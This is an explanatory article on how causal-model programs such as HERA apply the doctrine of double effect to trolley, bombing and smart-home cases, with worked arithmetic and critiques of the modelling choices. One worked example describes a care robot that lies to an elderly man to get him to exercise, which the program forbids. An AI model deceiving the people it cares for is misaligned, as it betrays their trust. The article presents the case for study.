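# How causal models of double effect decide trolley cases

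## Double effect, trolley cases and causal models

The doctrine of double effect is the ethical principle that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The doctrine has its roots in Catholic theology, and since the 1960s philosophers have tested it on imaginary cases, the best known of which involve runaway trolleys. Computer scientists have since written programs that apply the doctrine to a description of such a case and return a verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden". The description is a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on the others.

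### The four conditions

Most histories of double effect begin with Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense. He answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But Aquinas held that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, because his act is out of proportion to its end. Scholars disagree about whether he meant this reasoning as a general principle.

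Later theologians turned the idea into a checklist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces two versions, one by Joseph Mangan from 1949 and one from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1967. They differ in wording, but on either list a person may do something that he expects to have both a good and a bad effect only if:

1. the act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent (the nature of the act);
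2. he intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one (right intention);
3. the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about (no harm as means);
4. the good is weighty enough to justify the harm (proportionality).

Proportionality keeps the doctrine from excusing every unintended harm. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. Nobody's death was part of their plan, but they were still murderers because earning a living does not justify killing.

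Right intention and the ban on harmful means overlap only partly. On Foot's account, a person strictly intends whatever he aims at, whether as an end or as a means, so anyone who deliberately uses a harm as a means also intends it. But a person can also intend a harm without using it as a means. A man who fights off an attacker he has long wanted dead intends the death, yet his survival depends only on stopping the attack, so the death is not his means of surviving. Unlike right intention, which concerns what the agent has in mind, whether a harm is a means is a question of causal dependence. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* places it "in the order of causality, though not necessarily in the order of time", which makes the ban on harmful means the condition best suited to calculation.

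### Switch and Footbridge

Foot's essay also contains the first famous trolley case. The driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man framed and executed. Each can save five people by causing one death, yet most of us think the driver should steer onto the second track and are appalled by the judge. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by and added a case set on a bridge. Most later work uses these two cases.

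In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track. This would save the five but kill one workman on the side track, who also cannot get off in time.

In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five workmen, and the agent is standing on a bridge above the track. Only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing. If the agent pushes him, the trolley hits him, kills him and stops, and the five live.

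Most people who consider both cases judge that the bystander may throw the switch and that the agent on the bridge may not push. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2023) presents an early experiment of his, with 40 participants, in which judgments of the two cases differed significantly (χ² = 29.0, p < .001). Some participants could not explain their answers. One remarked that "the end result is the same" and wondered how to reconcile them. Not everyone accepts the usual pair of judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson herself argued in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.

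Utilitarianism gives full weight to the participant's remark. It permits an option a exactly when U(a) ≥ U(b) for every alternative b, where U(a) is the total value of everything that results from a. If each death counts as −1, then in Switch, throwing the switch scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. In Footbridge, pushing scores −1 and standing still scores −5. The rule therefore permits throwing the switch and pushing, and forbids standing by in either case. Counting each death as −10 or −1,000 multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change the verdicts. No scoring that depends only on how many people live and die can distinguish the two cases.

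Double effect can distinguish Switch from Footbridge because it also considers how the rescue works. Thomson asks whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could in Switch, by turning the trolley onto the empty side track, but not in Footbridge, where there would be nothing to put in the trolley's way. Foot draws a similar contrast between her driver and her judge. If the man on the narrow track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not get out and kill him. The judge needs his victim dead, so if hanging him proves difficult, the judge must find another way to kill him.

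On this reading the death in Switch is a side effect, and the harm to the man on the bridge is a means. Saving five at the cost of one satisfies proportionality both times. The doctrine therefore permits throwing the switch and forbids pushing, which matches the common judgment. (The vanishing test runs into trouble when the side track loops back towards the five, a variant that Thomson devised for the purpose.)

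A match on two cases is weak support, and neither Foot nor Thomson thought that double effect was the right explanation. Foot's counterexample is a hospital where making a certain gas would save five patients but would also release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect, since it helps no one, and the numbers are the same as in Switch, yet making the gas seems wrong. She concluded that our judgments are mostly explained by the duty not to injure people, which is stricter than the duty to help them. Thomson argued that shoving a man off a bridge infringes a right of his, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not by itself infringe anyone's. Flaws in the doctrine may therefore lead even a program that applies it faithfully to give an answer that many people would reject.

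Thomson shared one assumption with the doctrine's defenders, that a human act has internal structure. She wrote that the trolley cases show we should not treat an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure". In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail turned this idea into a psychological hypothesis. He proposed that people first compute a mental representation of the act, then apply to it a ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. His diagram of Footbridge breaks the push into a series of timed events and sorts them into end, means and side effects. A computer needs something equivalent to that diagram, and a causal model can provide it.

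### A causal model of a barbecue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the technique with a gas grill. A cut-down version, with smoke added, is enough here. It has six variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no: Knob (the gas is on), Igniter (someone has pressed it), Meat (there is meat on the grill), Flame, Cooked and Smoke. The first three take their values from outside the model. Each of the others has a structural equation, a rule that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes:

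- Flame = Knob × Igniter
- Cooked = Flame × Meat
- Smoke = Flame

Multiplying ones and zeros works like "and", so there is a flame only if the gas is on and someone has pressed the igniter. With Knob, Igniter and Meat all at 1, the equations give Flame = 1, Cooked = 1 and Smoke = 1. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a programming language. Flame determines Smoke, but blowing smoke across a cold grill doesn't light it.

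The use of interventions makes the equations causal. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a chosen value, keep every other equation and work out the results. If someone smothers the fire, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 0, so Cooked = 0 × 1 = 0 and Smoke = 0. Knob and Igniter stay at 1 because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. If someone instead installs a powerful fan, so that Smoke = 0, Flame is still 1 and Cooked is still 1 × 1 = 1, because Smoke does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation.

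These two calculations apply the but-for test, which Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law. X is a but-for cause of Y if X and Y both occurred and Y would not have occurred without X. In a yes/no model, this means that X = 1, Y = 1, and an intervention that sets X to 0 also sets Y to 0. Flame passes the test as a cause of Cooked, and Smoke fails it. For a cook whose end is dinner, the flame is therefore a means and the smoke is a side effect, and we can establish this without examining the cook's thoughts. The test has a known weakness when an effect has two sufficient causes. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, removing only one would not prevent the fire, so neither counts as a but-for cause.

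### What a list of outcomes leaves out

A program that receives only the final outcome of each option cannot apply double effect. Throwing the switch and pushing the man both leave five people alive and one dead, so the program must give the same answer for both, whereas double effect distinguishes them.

A more detailed record of events does not remove the difficulty. Even if it included where the body lay and where the trolley stopped, it would not show what would have happened had the man not been there. The order of events does not settle the matter either, since smoke from a cooking fire rises before the meat is done, but the meat does not need the smoke to cook. "Means" and "side effect" are claims about dependence, and a causal model states that dependence in its equations, where a program can test it. In a model of Footbridge, the collision with the man lies between the act and the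 good end, as the flame does in cooking, whereas in a model of Switch it is a side effect like the smoke.

But users of HERA, a software library that checks ethical principles against causal models, must write a model's equations before they can check a principle against it, as the library's developers explain in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, counts this as an important concern because the software cannot revise its causal graph when new information arrives.

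A modeler has more freedom in choosing variables than in choosing equations. Halpern and Hitchcock say that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. One can test an equation, for example, by smothering the flame and seeing whether the meat stays raw. But, they write, "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." Halpern and Judea Pearl had already warned in *Causes and Explanations* that the amount of detail in a model can change what counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock do not conclude that all models are equally good. A lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to be able to defend his model, and if a causal claim kept flipping between true and false as one added variables, that would be a good reason to distrust any one model in the series.

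Besides writing the equations, someone programming double effect must assign values to the variables and list what the agent intends. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how these choices affected a smart home they had programmed. A fire breaks out at night, and the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, or do both. People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime. They leave if they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, and they are safe if they leave. Safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because they use electricity. Doing both yields 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing yields 0, so a utilitarian house would get everybody out.

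The double-effect house refused because its model made the lights a harmful means. If the lights are set to 0, nobody can see, leave or be safe, so the lights are a but-for cause of safety, and they also carry a negative value. The developers did not expect this and at first could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect, downstream of the lights. This adds a variable, Power used = Lights on, which takes over the −1. Setting Power used to 0 leaves everybody safe, so the negative value now belongs to a side effect, like the smoke, and the ban on harmful means no longer rules out the action. The total is still 9. The fire, the house and the doctrine are the same in both versions, and only the place of the −1 has changed. This raises the question of how much of a program's "forbidden" verdict in a trolley case comes from double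 effect, and how much from the person who wrote the model.

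## From a trolley story to a verdict, step by step

The smart home took its double-effect test from HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), which grew out of work on a puzzle about a rescue robot. Alan Winfield and colleagues had built a robot that moves in front of people, played by other robots, to keep them from wandering into danger. This causes them slight discomfort. If two people are equally far away, the robot may dither and save neither, according to slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course. Martin Mose Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016) applied the doctrine to this dilemma. He reduced the question of whether it permits an act to whether a certain logical formula is true. In an abstract from the same year, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, he argued that formal tools make assumptions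 clear and force people to make conceptual choices.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) turned the idea into software in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. Their program takes a model of a situation and an ethical principle, and returns a verdict and the conditions the act meets or violates. A robot named IMMANUEL can state the verdict and the reason aloud.

### The causal agency model

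HERA's models have six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- **A** is the set of action variables, one for each thing the agent could do.
- **C** is the set of consequence variables.
- **F** is the set of structural equations, one for each consequence.
- **I** contains one set of intentions for each action.
- **u** assigns a utility, which is a whole number, to each action and consequence.
- **W** is the set of options. Each option sets one action to 1 and all the others to 0.

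Every variable is either 1 or 0, as in the barbecue model, and ¬c means that c does not happen. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables, so the program can start from the chosen action, work out the consequences that depend only on actions, then the consequences that depend on those, and so on.

A set of intentions must include the act itself, cannot contain both c and ¬c, and can otherwise contain only things that the act causally influences. In this formalism, a bystander in Switch cannot intend good weather by throwing the switch, because throwing it does not affect the weather.

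In HERA's notation, y ⇝ z means that y is a but-for cause of z in a given option. Read literally, Lindner and colleagues' 2017 description of interventions leaves every variable not set by hand at its old value, so nothing could cause anything else. Lindner and Bentzen corrected the wording a year later in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, where the program recalculates the other variables from their equations. The 2017 examples work only with the corrected wording.

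A "direct consequence" of an act is anything in C that would not have happened without the act, which makes the act its but-for cause. The name is a little misleading, because a direct consequence can lie many steps down a causal chain.

### The five conditions

HERA permits an act a under double effect if all of the following hold:

1. **u(a) ≥ 0.** The act itself is good or neutral.
2. **u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c.** The agent intends nothing bad.
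3. **u(c) > 0 for at least one intended c.** The agent intends some good consequence.
4. **There are no consequences c and d with c ⇝ d, u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0.** Nothing bad is a but-for cause of anything good.
5. **u(cons_a) > 0**, where cons_a is the set of direct consequences of a. The utilities of everything the act causes add up to more than zero.

These are the four traditional conditions, with right intention split in two. Condition 5 stands in for proportionality. It depends only on the act in question, whereas a utilitarian compares the act with its alternatives.

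### Switch, line by line

Lindner and colleagues model Switch with two actions and two consequences. Throwing the switch is a1 and refraining is a2. The death of the one workman is c1, and the death of the five is c2. The equations are:

- c1 := a1 (the one dies if the bystander throws the switch)
- c2 := ¬a1 (the five die if the bystander does not throw it)

The deaths have utilities u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5, and the survivals have u(¬c1) = 1 and u(¬c2) = 5. The bystander who throws the switch intends to throw it and to prevent the five deaths, so his set of intentions is {a1, ¬c2}. The paper lists no utility for the act itself, but the 2017 verdict requires it to be at least 0, because a negative utility would fail condition 1. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, uses a related model that gives both acting and refraining a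 utility of 0.

Suppose the bystander throws the switch. Then a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, so c1 = 1 (the one dies) and c2 = 1 − 1 = 0 (the five live). To find out what the act caused, we intervene to set a1 to 0, which gives c1 = 0 and c2 = 1. Without the act, the one would have lived and the five would have died, so both c1 and ¬c2 are direct consequences.

We can now check the conditions in order.

1. u(a1) = 0, so the act is neutral. Pass.
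2. The bystander intends a1, worth 0, and ¬c2, worth 5. Neither is negative. Pass.
3. He intends ¬c2, and 5 > 0. Pass.
4. The only bad consequence is c1, and the only good one is ¬c2. If we set c1 to 0 but leave a1 at 1, then c2 is still 1 − 1 = 0. The five live whether or not the one dies, so c1 is not a but-for cause of their survival. Pass.
5. The direct consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4. Pass.

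HERA therefore permits throwing the switch. Condition 4 works as a simple version of Thomson's vanishing test, and the act passes because c1 does not appear in the equation for c2.

The last step depends on a generous reading of the 2017 definition. In that definition, a direct consequence is a variable, but ¬c2 is the negation of one. If we excluded negations, the act's only direct consequence would be the one death, the total would be −1, and throwing the switch would be impermissible under HERA. To get the published verdict, we have to count the survival of the five as something the act causes.

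### The robot that lies

A second example has a different causal shape. A care robot is trying to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, and he is very unmotivated. The robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it works. The model is a single chain:

- c1 := a1 (the lie gives Mr. Smith a false belief)
- c2 := c1 (the false belief motivates him)
- c3 := c2 (his motivation gets him exercising)
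- c4 := c3 (exercise makes him healthy)

The false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy has +5, and being unhealthy has −5. The middle links have no stated utilities, and we can take these to be 0. The robot intends to lie and to make Mr. Smith healthy, so its set of intentions is {a1, c4}.

If the robot lies, all four consequences equal 1. If we set a1 to 0, all four become 0, so they are all direct consequences of the lie. Their total utility is −1 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 4, the same as for throwing the switch. With the lie itself assigned a utility of 0, conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass.

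Condition 4 fails. If a1 stays at 1, so that the robot still tells the lie, but c1 is set to 0, so that Mr. Smith doesn't believe it, then c2, c3 and c4 are all 0. He does not become healthy without the false belief, so c1 ⇝ c4. Since u(c1) = −1 and u(c4) = 5, something bad is a means to something good, and HERA forbids the lie.

The robot's plan satisfies condition 2, which forbids intending anything bad, only because the modeler left Mr. Smith's false belief (c1) out of the robot's intentions. By Foot's standard the robot does intend that belief, since the plan requires Mr. Smith to believe the lie. If we add c1 to the set of intentions, the plan fails condition 2 as well. The verdict stays the same here because the lie already makes the plan fail the causal test.

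Lindner and colleagues describe another way to encode what is wrong with lying. Some consequentialists object to lies because false beliefs are bad, which justifies the −1 on c1. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can move the −1 from c1 to a1. The lie then fails condition 1, and it passes condition 4 because the false belief is worth 0. The robot still must not lie, but now because lying is a bad act rather than because it uses a bad means.

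### What the modeler types in

In both examples, the program only does arithmetic on inputs that a person supplied. The Edinburgh course slides, for instance, show each model as a text file with the actions, consequences and other parts written out.

The first step is to choose the **variables**. The HERA model of Switch has only two actions and two deaths, with no trolley, track or lever. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian version has six variables, one for each person's survival. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) also tracks the positions of the lever and the tram, and lets the tram advance in two timed steps. This last model also yields "permitted" for Switch under double effect, so the extra detail doesn't change the verdict in this case.

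The program gets all its causal information from the equations. Switch passes condition 4 because the modeler wrote c2 := ¬a1, without c1. That equation fairly describes the story, since the side track leads away from the five, but the program cannot check it against the track layout.

The utilities are more open to dispute. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, use the same model of Switch and remark that one could just as well value the survivals at 0, because the people on the tracks were already alive, though escaping from danger seems to be worth something. They leave the question open because their findings concern other principles and do not depend on it, but the double effect verdict does. If u(¬c1) = u(¬c2) = 0, the bystander no longer intends anything of positive value, so condition 3 fails. The direct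 consequences now total −1 + 0 = −1, so condition 5 fails too. Throwing the switch would then be impermissible in HERA, even though the causal structure is unchanged. A utilitarian would still throw it, since −1 is better than −5.

Acts also have utilities, so the modeler's choice of utility can settle a case before any causal test. Lindner and Möllney note that someone who sees no moral difference between pulling the lever and causing the death could give pulling a negative utility, and pulling would then fail condition 1 in Switch. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give pulling the lever a utility of 0 in Switch but give pushing the man −1 in Footbridge. Pushing therefore fails once because the man's death is a means and again because the modelers gave the push itself a negative utility. Only the first failure depends on the distinction between means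 and side effects.

The **intentions** come last. Suppose the bystander, like the man who has long wanted his attacker dead, is glad of the chance to kill the workman on the side track. We keep every equation and utility but change his intentions to {a1, c1, ¬c2}. Condition 2 now fails because u(c1) = −1, so HERA forbids the act even though its results are the same. The program cannot infer this motive, so the modeler has to include c1 in the list of intentions.

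Later work has tried to reduce how much the modeler must specify. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action in HERA's Kantian models. Their system, Juno, asks instead for one list of overall goals and treats a consequence as a goal of an action if it is on the list and the action causes it. Lindner and colleagues had earlier addressed uncertainty about the utilities. They let a robot hold several models at once, each with a probability, and update the probabilities when people praise or punish something. In their toy example, the robot begins with four equally likely models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad and killing three people being good or bad. After it sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a killing, the probability that double effect permits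 baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that double effect permits killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The modeler still supplies the variables, equations and intentions.

### The published verdicts

Lindner and colleagues applied three principles to three dilemmas. In the boat dilemma, everyone on an overloaded boat will drown unless the crew keeps it afloat by throwing the biggest person overboard.

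| Principle | Switch: throw | Switch: refrain | Boat: throw him over | Boat: refrain | Lie: tell it | Lie: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

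The utilitarian row comes from adding up the utilities of everything that holds in each option. In Switch, throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must throw it.

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another option dominates it. To dominate, an option must keep all the good consequences of the other, add no bad ones, and improve on it in at least one respect. Throwing the switch loses a good consequence of refraining, the one workman's survival, so it does not dominate. Refraining loses the survival of the five, so it doesn't dominate either, and the principle permits both. The principle also permits both telling the lie and not telling it, since telling it creates a false belief and not telling it leaves Mr. Smith unhealthy.

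Among the cases of acting rather than refraining, double effect gives a different verdict from utilitarianism only on the lie. It permits throwing the big man overboard because he would have drowned anyway, so the act is not a but-for cause of his death. The developers wanted several principles partly so that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict. Bentzen had suggested instead that different principles suit different settings, with Pareto for most civilian robots and double effect for disasters, where many lives may be at stake.

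### Three answers on refraining

The entries in the double-effect row are "not applicable" wherever the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that refraining, as they model it, has no real direct consequences, so it makes no sense to apply the principle to it. Later in the same discussion, though, they say that double effect permits refraining in Switch, because the agent's intentions are virtuous and the deaths are not part of a plan to bring about the good. They also say it permits refraining from the lie. If we apply the five conditions exactly as printed, refraining comes out as neither "not applicable" nor permitted.

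Suppose the bystander refrains. Then a2 = 1 and a1 = 0, so c1 = 0 and c2 = 1. The one lives and the five die. To see what refraining caused, we set a2 to 0 and leave a1 at 0. The equations for c1 and c2 depend only on a1, so nothing changes, and refraining has no direct consequences. For intentions, we can follow Lindner and Möllney, who hold that an agent who refrains intends only the refraining itself, {a2}. Conditions 1 and 2 pass because u(a2) = 0, and condition 4 passes because refraining causes nothing that could serve as a means. Condition 3 fails because the agent intends no good consequence. Condition 5 also fails, because it requires a total utility greater than 0, and with no consequences the total is 0. On a literal reading, refraining is therefore forbidden.

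Refraining fails condition 3 whatever motive we give the bystander. His intentions cannot be {a2, ¬c1}, for example, which would mean that he refrains in order to spare the one workman. The model's definition requires an act to causally influence whatever the agent intends by it, and a2 influences nothing. Juno's rule for inferring goals would give the same result, because an action that causes nothing can have no goals.

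The literal answer is hard to accept as a reading of the doctrine, because in the lying case it would forbid the robot both to lie and to refrain from lying, leaving it no permissible option. "Not applicable" fits the tradition better, since the old checklists cover acts that have both a good and a bad effect, and refraining in this model has neither. But the program then gives no verdict on a bystander who watches five people die. The choice also affects the comparison with utilitarianism, which forbids refraining in Switch. The two principles give different verdicts on refraining if double effect permits it, but match completely on Switch if double effect forbids it too.

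All three answers result from giving refraining its own variable and keeping that variable out of every equation. Lindner and colleagues give a practical reason for the separate variable. With three or more options, an agent who does not throw the switch might do something else rather than nothing. They also say that their model captures the moral idea that refraining never directly causes harm but may let it happen, which philosophers call the difference between doing and allowing.

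A simpler case from Lindner and Möllney isolates the effect. The trolley threatens one person, and the agent can pull a lever (a1), which sends it towards one other person, or refrain (a2). One person dies either way, and the two deaths have equal utility. The equations are d1 := ¬a1 for the person on the main track and d2 := a1 for the person on the side track. Lindner and Möllney apply a do-no-harm principle, which forbids an act if it causes anything bad. The principle forbids pulling the lever because setting a1 to 0 would save the second person. It permits refraining because setting a2 to 0 would not save the first. The verdicts differ because only a1 appears in the equations.

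The last test sets a2 to 0 and leaves a1 at 0, which describes a bystander who neither throws the switch nor refrains. W has no such option, since each of its options contains exactly one action. Refraining comes out as causing nothing because the program compares it with this impossible situation rather than with throwing the switch.

Suppose we treat "a1 = 0" as the act of refraining in Switch and drop a2. The alternative to refraining is now throwing, where c1 = 1 and c2 = 0. Refraining therefore causes both the survival of the one and the death of the five. The bystander can now intend to spare the one workman, which satisfies condition 3. Condition 4 holds too, because the one survives whether or not the five die. Only condition 5 fails, because the total is 1 − 5 = −4. Refraining is still forbidden, but now because sparing one person does not justify letting five die, which is a reason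 that a defender of double effect would recognize. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel changed condition 5 to add up everything in the final state, whether or not the agent caused it. Under that version, doing nothing in Switch would again score −4.

We could also keep a2 and use it in the equation for the five deaths, replacing c2 := ¬a1 with c2 := a2. The new equation gives the same results as the old one for both of the bystander's actual options. The one dies if he throws the switch, the five die if he refrains, and the utilitarian scores are still 4 and −4. But suppose he throws the switch, and we test whether this saved the five by setting a1 to 0. Since a2 is still 0, c2 = 0, and the five survive even though nobody has thrown the switch. Throwing it is therefore no longer a but-for cause of their rescue. Its only direct consequence is the death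 of the one, so the total is −1 and HERA forbids it. The two equations disagree only about a bystander who neither acts nor refrains, so we could not learn which is correct by observing real bystanders. Yet double effect permits throwing the switch under the old equation and forbids it under the new one.

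## Four tests for whether a harm is a means

HERA classes a harm as a means if removing the harm, with the act left in place, would also remove something good. At least three other programs draw the same distinction by other methods. All four give the usual answers on standard cases, but the modeler must supply different information for each, and their answers differ on some slightly altered cases.

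An early program had no such test. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007) wrote trolley cases as logic programs, which are lists of rules of the form "H is true if B is true". Their version of Switch had a rule that if the trolley turns aside and kills someone, the rescue involves an unintentional killing. Their version of Footbridge had a rule that if a human body stops the trolley and someone dies, the rescue involves an intentional killing. A further rule excluded intentional killing.

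Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that the programmer had written the moral answer into the story. The fact that "a human body stops the trolley and someone dies" doesn't settle whether the killing is intentional, so the program relies on a label that someone attached in advance. Every new story also needs its own labels. They wanted a program to work out whether a harm is a means from a description of the world with no ethics in it.

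### Removing the harm

Pereira and Saptawijaya's later paper, *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, tests whether a harm E is a means to a goal G with the sentence "If E had not happened, G would not have happened." If the sentence is true, the harm is a means and the act is impermissible. If it is false, the harm is a side effect and the test does not rule out the act.

The modeler supplies the rules, a list of background facts that may or may not hold, one harm and one goal. The program then takes three steps, which follow Judea Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals but leave out the probabilities:

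1. **Abduction.** The program finds background facts that explain why the harm and the goal both came about, and adds them to the rules.
2. **Intervention.** It makes the harm false and blocks any rule that would make it true again. Everything else stays as it was.
3. **Prediction.** It works out what follows and checks whether the goal is now false.

They ran the test on two military cases from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In terror bombing, a country bombs a civilian target so that the deaths will frighten the enemy into ending the war. In tactical bombing, it bombs a military target, which ends the war but also kills the same number of civilians nearby. Written as structural equations, the rules for terror bombing form a single chain:

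- Civilian target hit := Terror bombing
- Civilians killed := Civilian target hit
- Enemy terrorized := Civilians killed
- War ends := Enemy terrorized

The program starts from the observation that civilians died and the war ended. The only explanation is that the terror bombing took place, so the program sets Terror bombing to 1. It then sets Civilians killed directly to 0, which makes Enemy terrorized and War ends 0 as well. The war would not have ended without the deaths, so the deaths are a means and the bombing is impermissible.

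The rules for tactical bombing branch instead:

- Military target hit := Tactical bombing
- War ends := Military target hit
- Civilians killed := Tactical bombing

Again there is only one explanation, Tactical bombing = 1. Setting Civilians killed to 0 leaves Military target hit at 1, so War ends stays at 1. The deaths are therefore a side effect, and the bombing is permissible. A utilitarian who compares only the number of deaths and the end of the war must treat the two raids alike.

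This answers much of the complaint about the 2007 program, because neither set of rules contains a label such as "intentional" and both verdicts come from the same question. But the modeler still writes new rules for each story and decides which effect is the harm and which is the goal.

HERA's but-for test would give the same answers here, because it also sets the harm to 0 and recalculates. HERA does not need abduction, because the user specifies which act the agent chose. Pereira and Saptawijaya's forest-fire example shows when abduction matters. Lightning has struck, leaves have blown onto the ground and the forest has burned. A storm alone would explain all this, and so would a storm together with a careless barbecue. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned if there was a barbecue, but not if there was only a storm. The program can select the explanation with the fewest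 assumptions, here the storm alone, but Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the choice between explanations as a practical matter for the modeler. When the background facts are uncertain, that choice can determine whether a harm counts as a means.

The modeler names the agent's goal, and the program treats any harm that the goal depends on as a means. The test has no list of intentions, so a pilot who bombs the military target and is also delighted to kill civilians gets the same verdict as one who regrets their deaths.

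### Removing the people involved

The counterfactual test changes only what happens to the victim, whereas *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) removes the victim, along with everyone and everything else involved in the harm. If the good result still follows, the harm is a side effect; otherwise it is a means. This is close to Thomson's vanishing test, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord credit the philosopher John Pollock with the inspiration.

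Their program takes in a set of logical statements, Γ, which describes the situation and includes general laws, such as how a trolley moves. Facts that can change over time, such as "P3 is dead", are known as fluents. The modeler also supplies utilities, a list of forbidden acts and the agent's obligations. To test whether a fluent f is a means to a later fluent g, the program needs two sets:

- ⊙(f) contains the names that occur in f. If f is "P3 is dead", it contains P3.
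- ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) contains every statement in Γ that mentions none of those names.

The second set describes the world without P3. According to the explanation in the paper, f is a means to g if both hold in the full story but g no longer holds in this reduced one. The printed formula is different. Its crucial part reads

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂),

where ⊢ means "implies" and t₂ is the later time. The minus sign removes the statements that the explanation keeps, and keeps the ones that it removes.

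A miniature Footbridge makes the difference plain. Suppose Γ contains three statements:

1. A trolley is rolling towards P1 and P2.
2. A rolling trolley kills everyone ahead of it unless something stops it.
3. The agent pushes P3 in front of the trolley, which kills P3 and stops the trolley.

Only statement 3 mentions P3. If we follow the explanation, we delete it and keep statements 1 and 2, which imply that P1 and P2 die. The rescue fails without P3, so his death is a means. If we follow the printed formula, we subtract statements 1 and 2 and keep only statement 3, which does not imply that P1 and P2 die. P3's death is then not a means, and pushing him passes the test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that pushing him fails it, which fits the explanation, so the subtraction looks like a misprint.

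Their simulations use two people on the main track instead of five. P1 is at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch scenario, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto a second track, where it will kill P3. In the push scenario, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto the main track at position 3, which will kill him and stop the trolley. The models contain 39 and 38 statements.

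Besides the means clause, the program has clauses for the rest of the doctrine, which require that the act not be forbidden, that its benefits exceed its harms by a set margin, and that the agent intend something good and nothing bad. Switching the trolley satisfies every clause, while pushing P3 fails only the means clause. If we delete P3 from the switch scenario, the trolley still turns onto the second track and the two people live, but if we delete him from the push scenario, nothing stops the trolley.

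Pushing passes the intention clause because the program derives intentions from obligations. The modeler includes an obligation to save P1 and P2. Under an inference rule, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it believes it is in a certain situation, believes it has the obligation in that situation, and really does have it. The program therefore derives an intention that P1 and P2 live, but it cannot derive one that P3 die, so it finds no bad intention in either scenario. Foot would say the pusher intends the harm he uses, but in this program only the means clause separates the two cases.

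A model can still include bad motives as separate statements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with double effect. So we cannot tell whether a system complies from its inputs and outputs alone. Knowing its utilities would not be enough either, since winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few of them intend to win it.

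The need to represent intentions is also why the program uses a more elaborate logic than the others. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If we treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts our assumption. Statements about belief and intention carry the same risk, so the program uses special operators that block the replacement.

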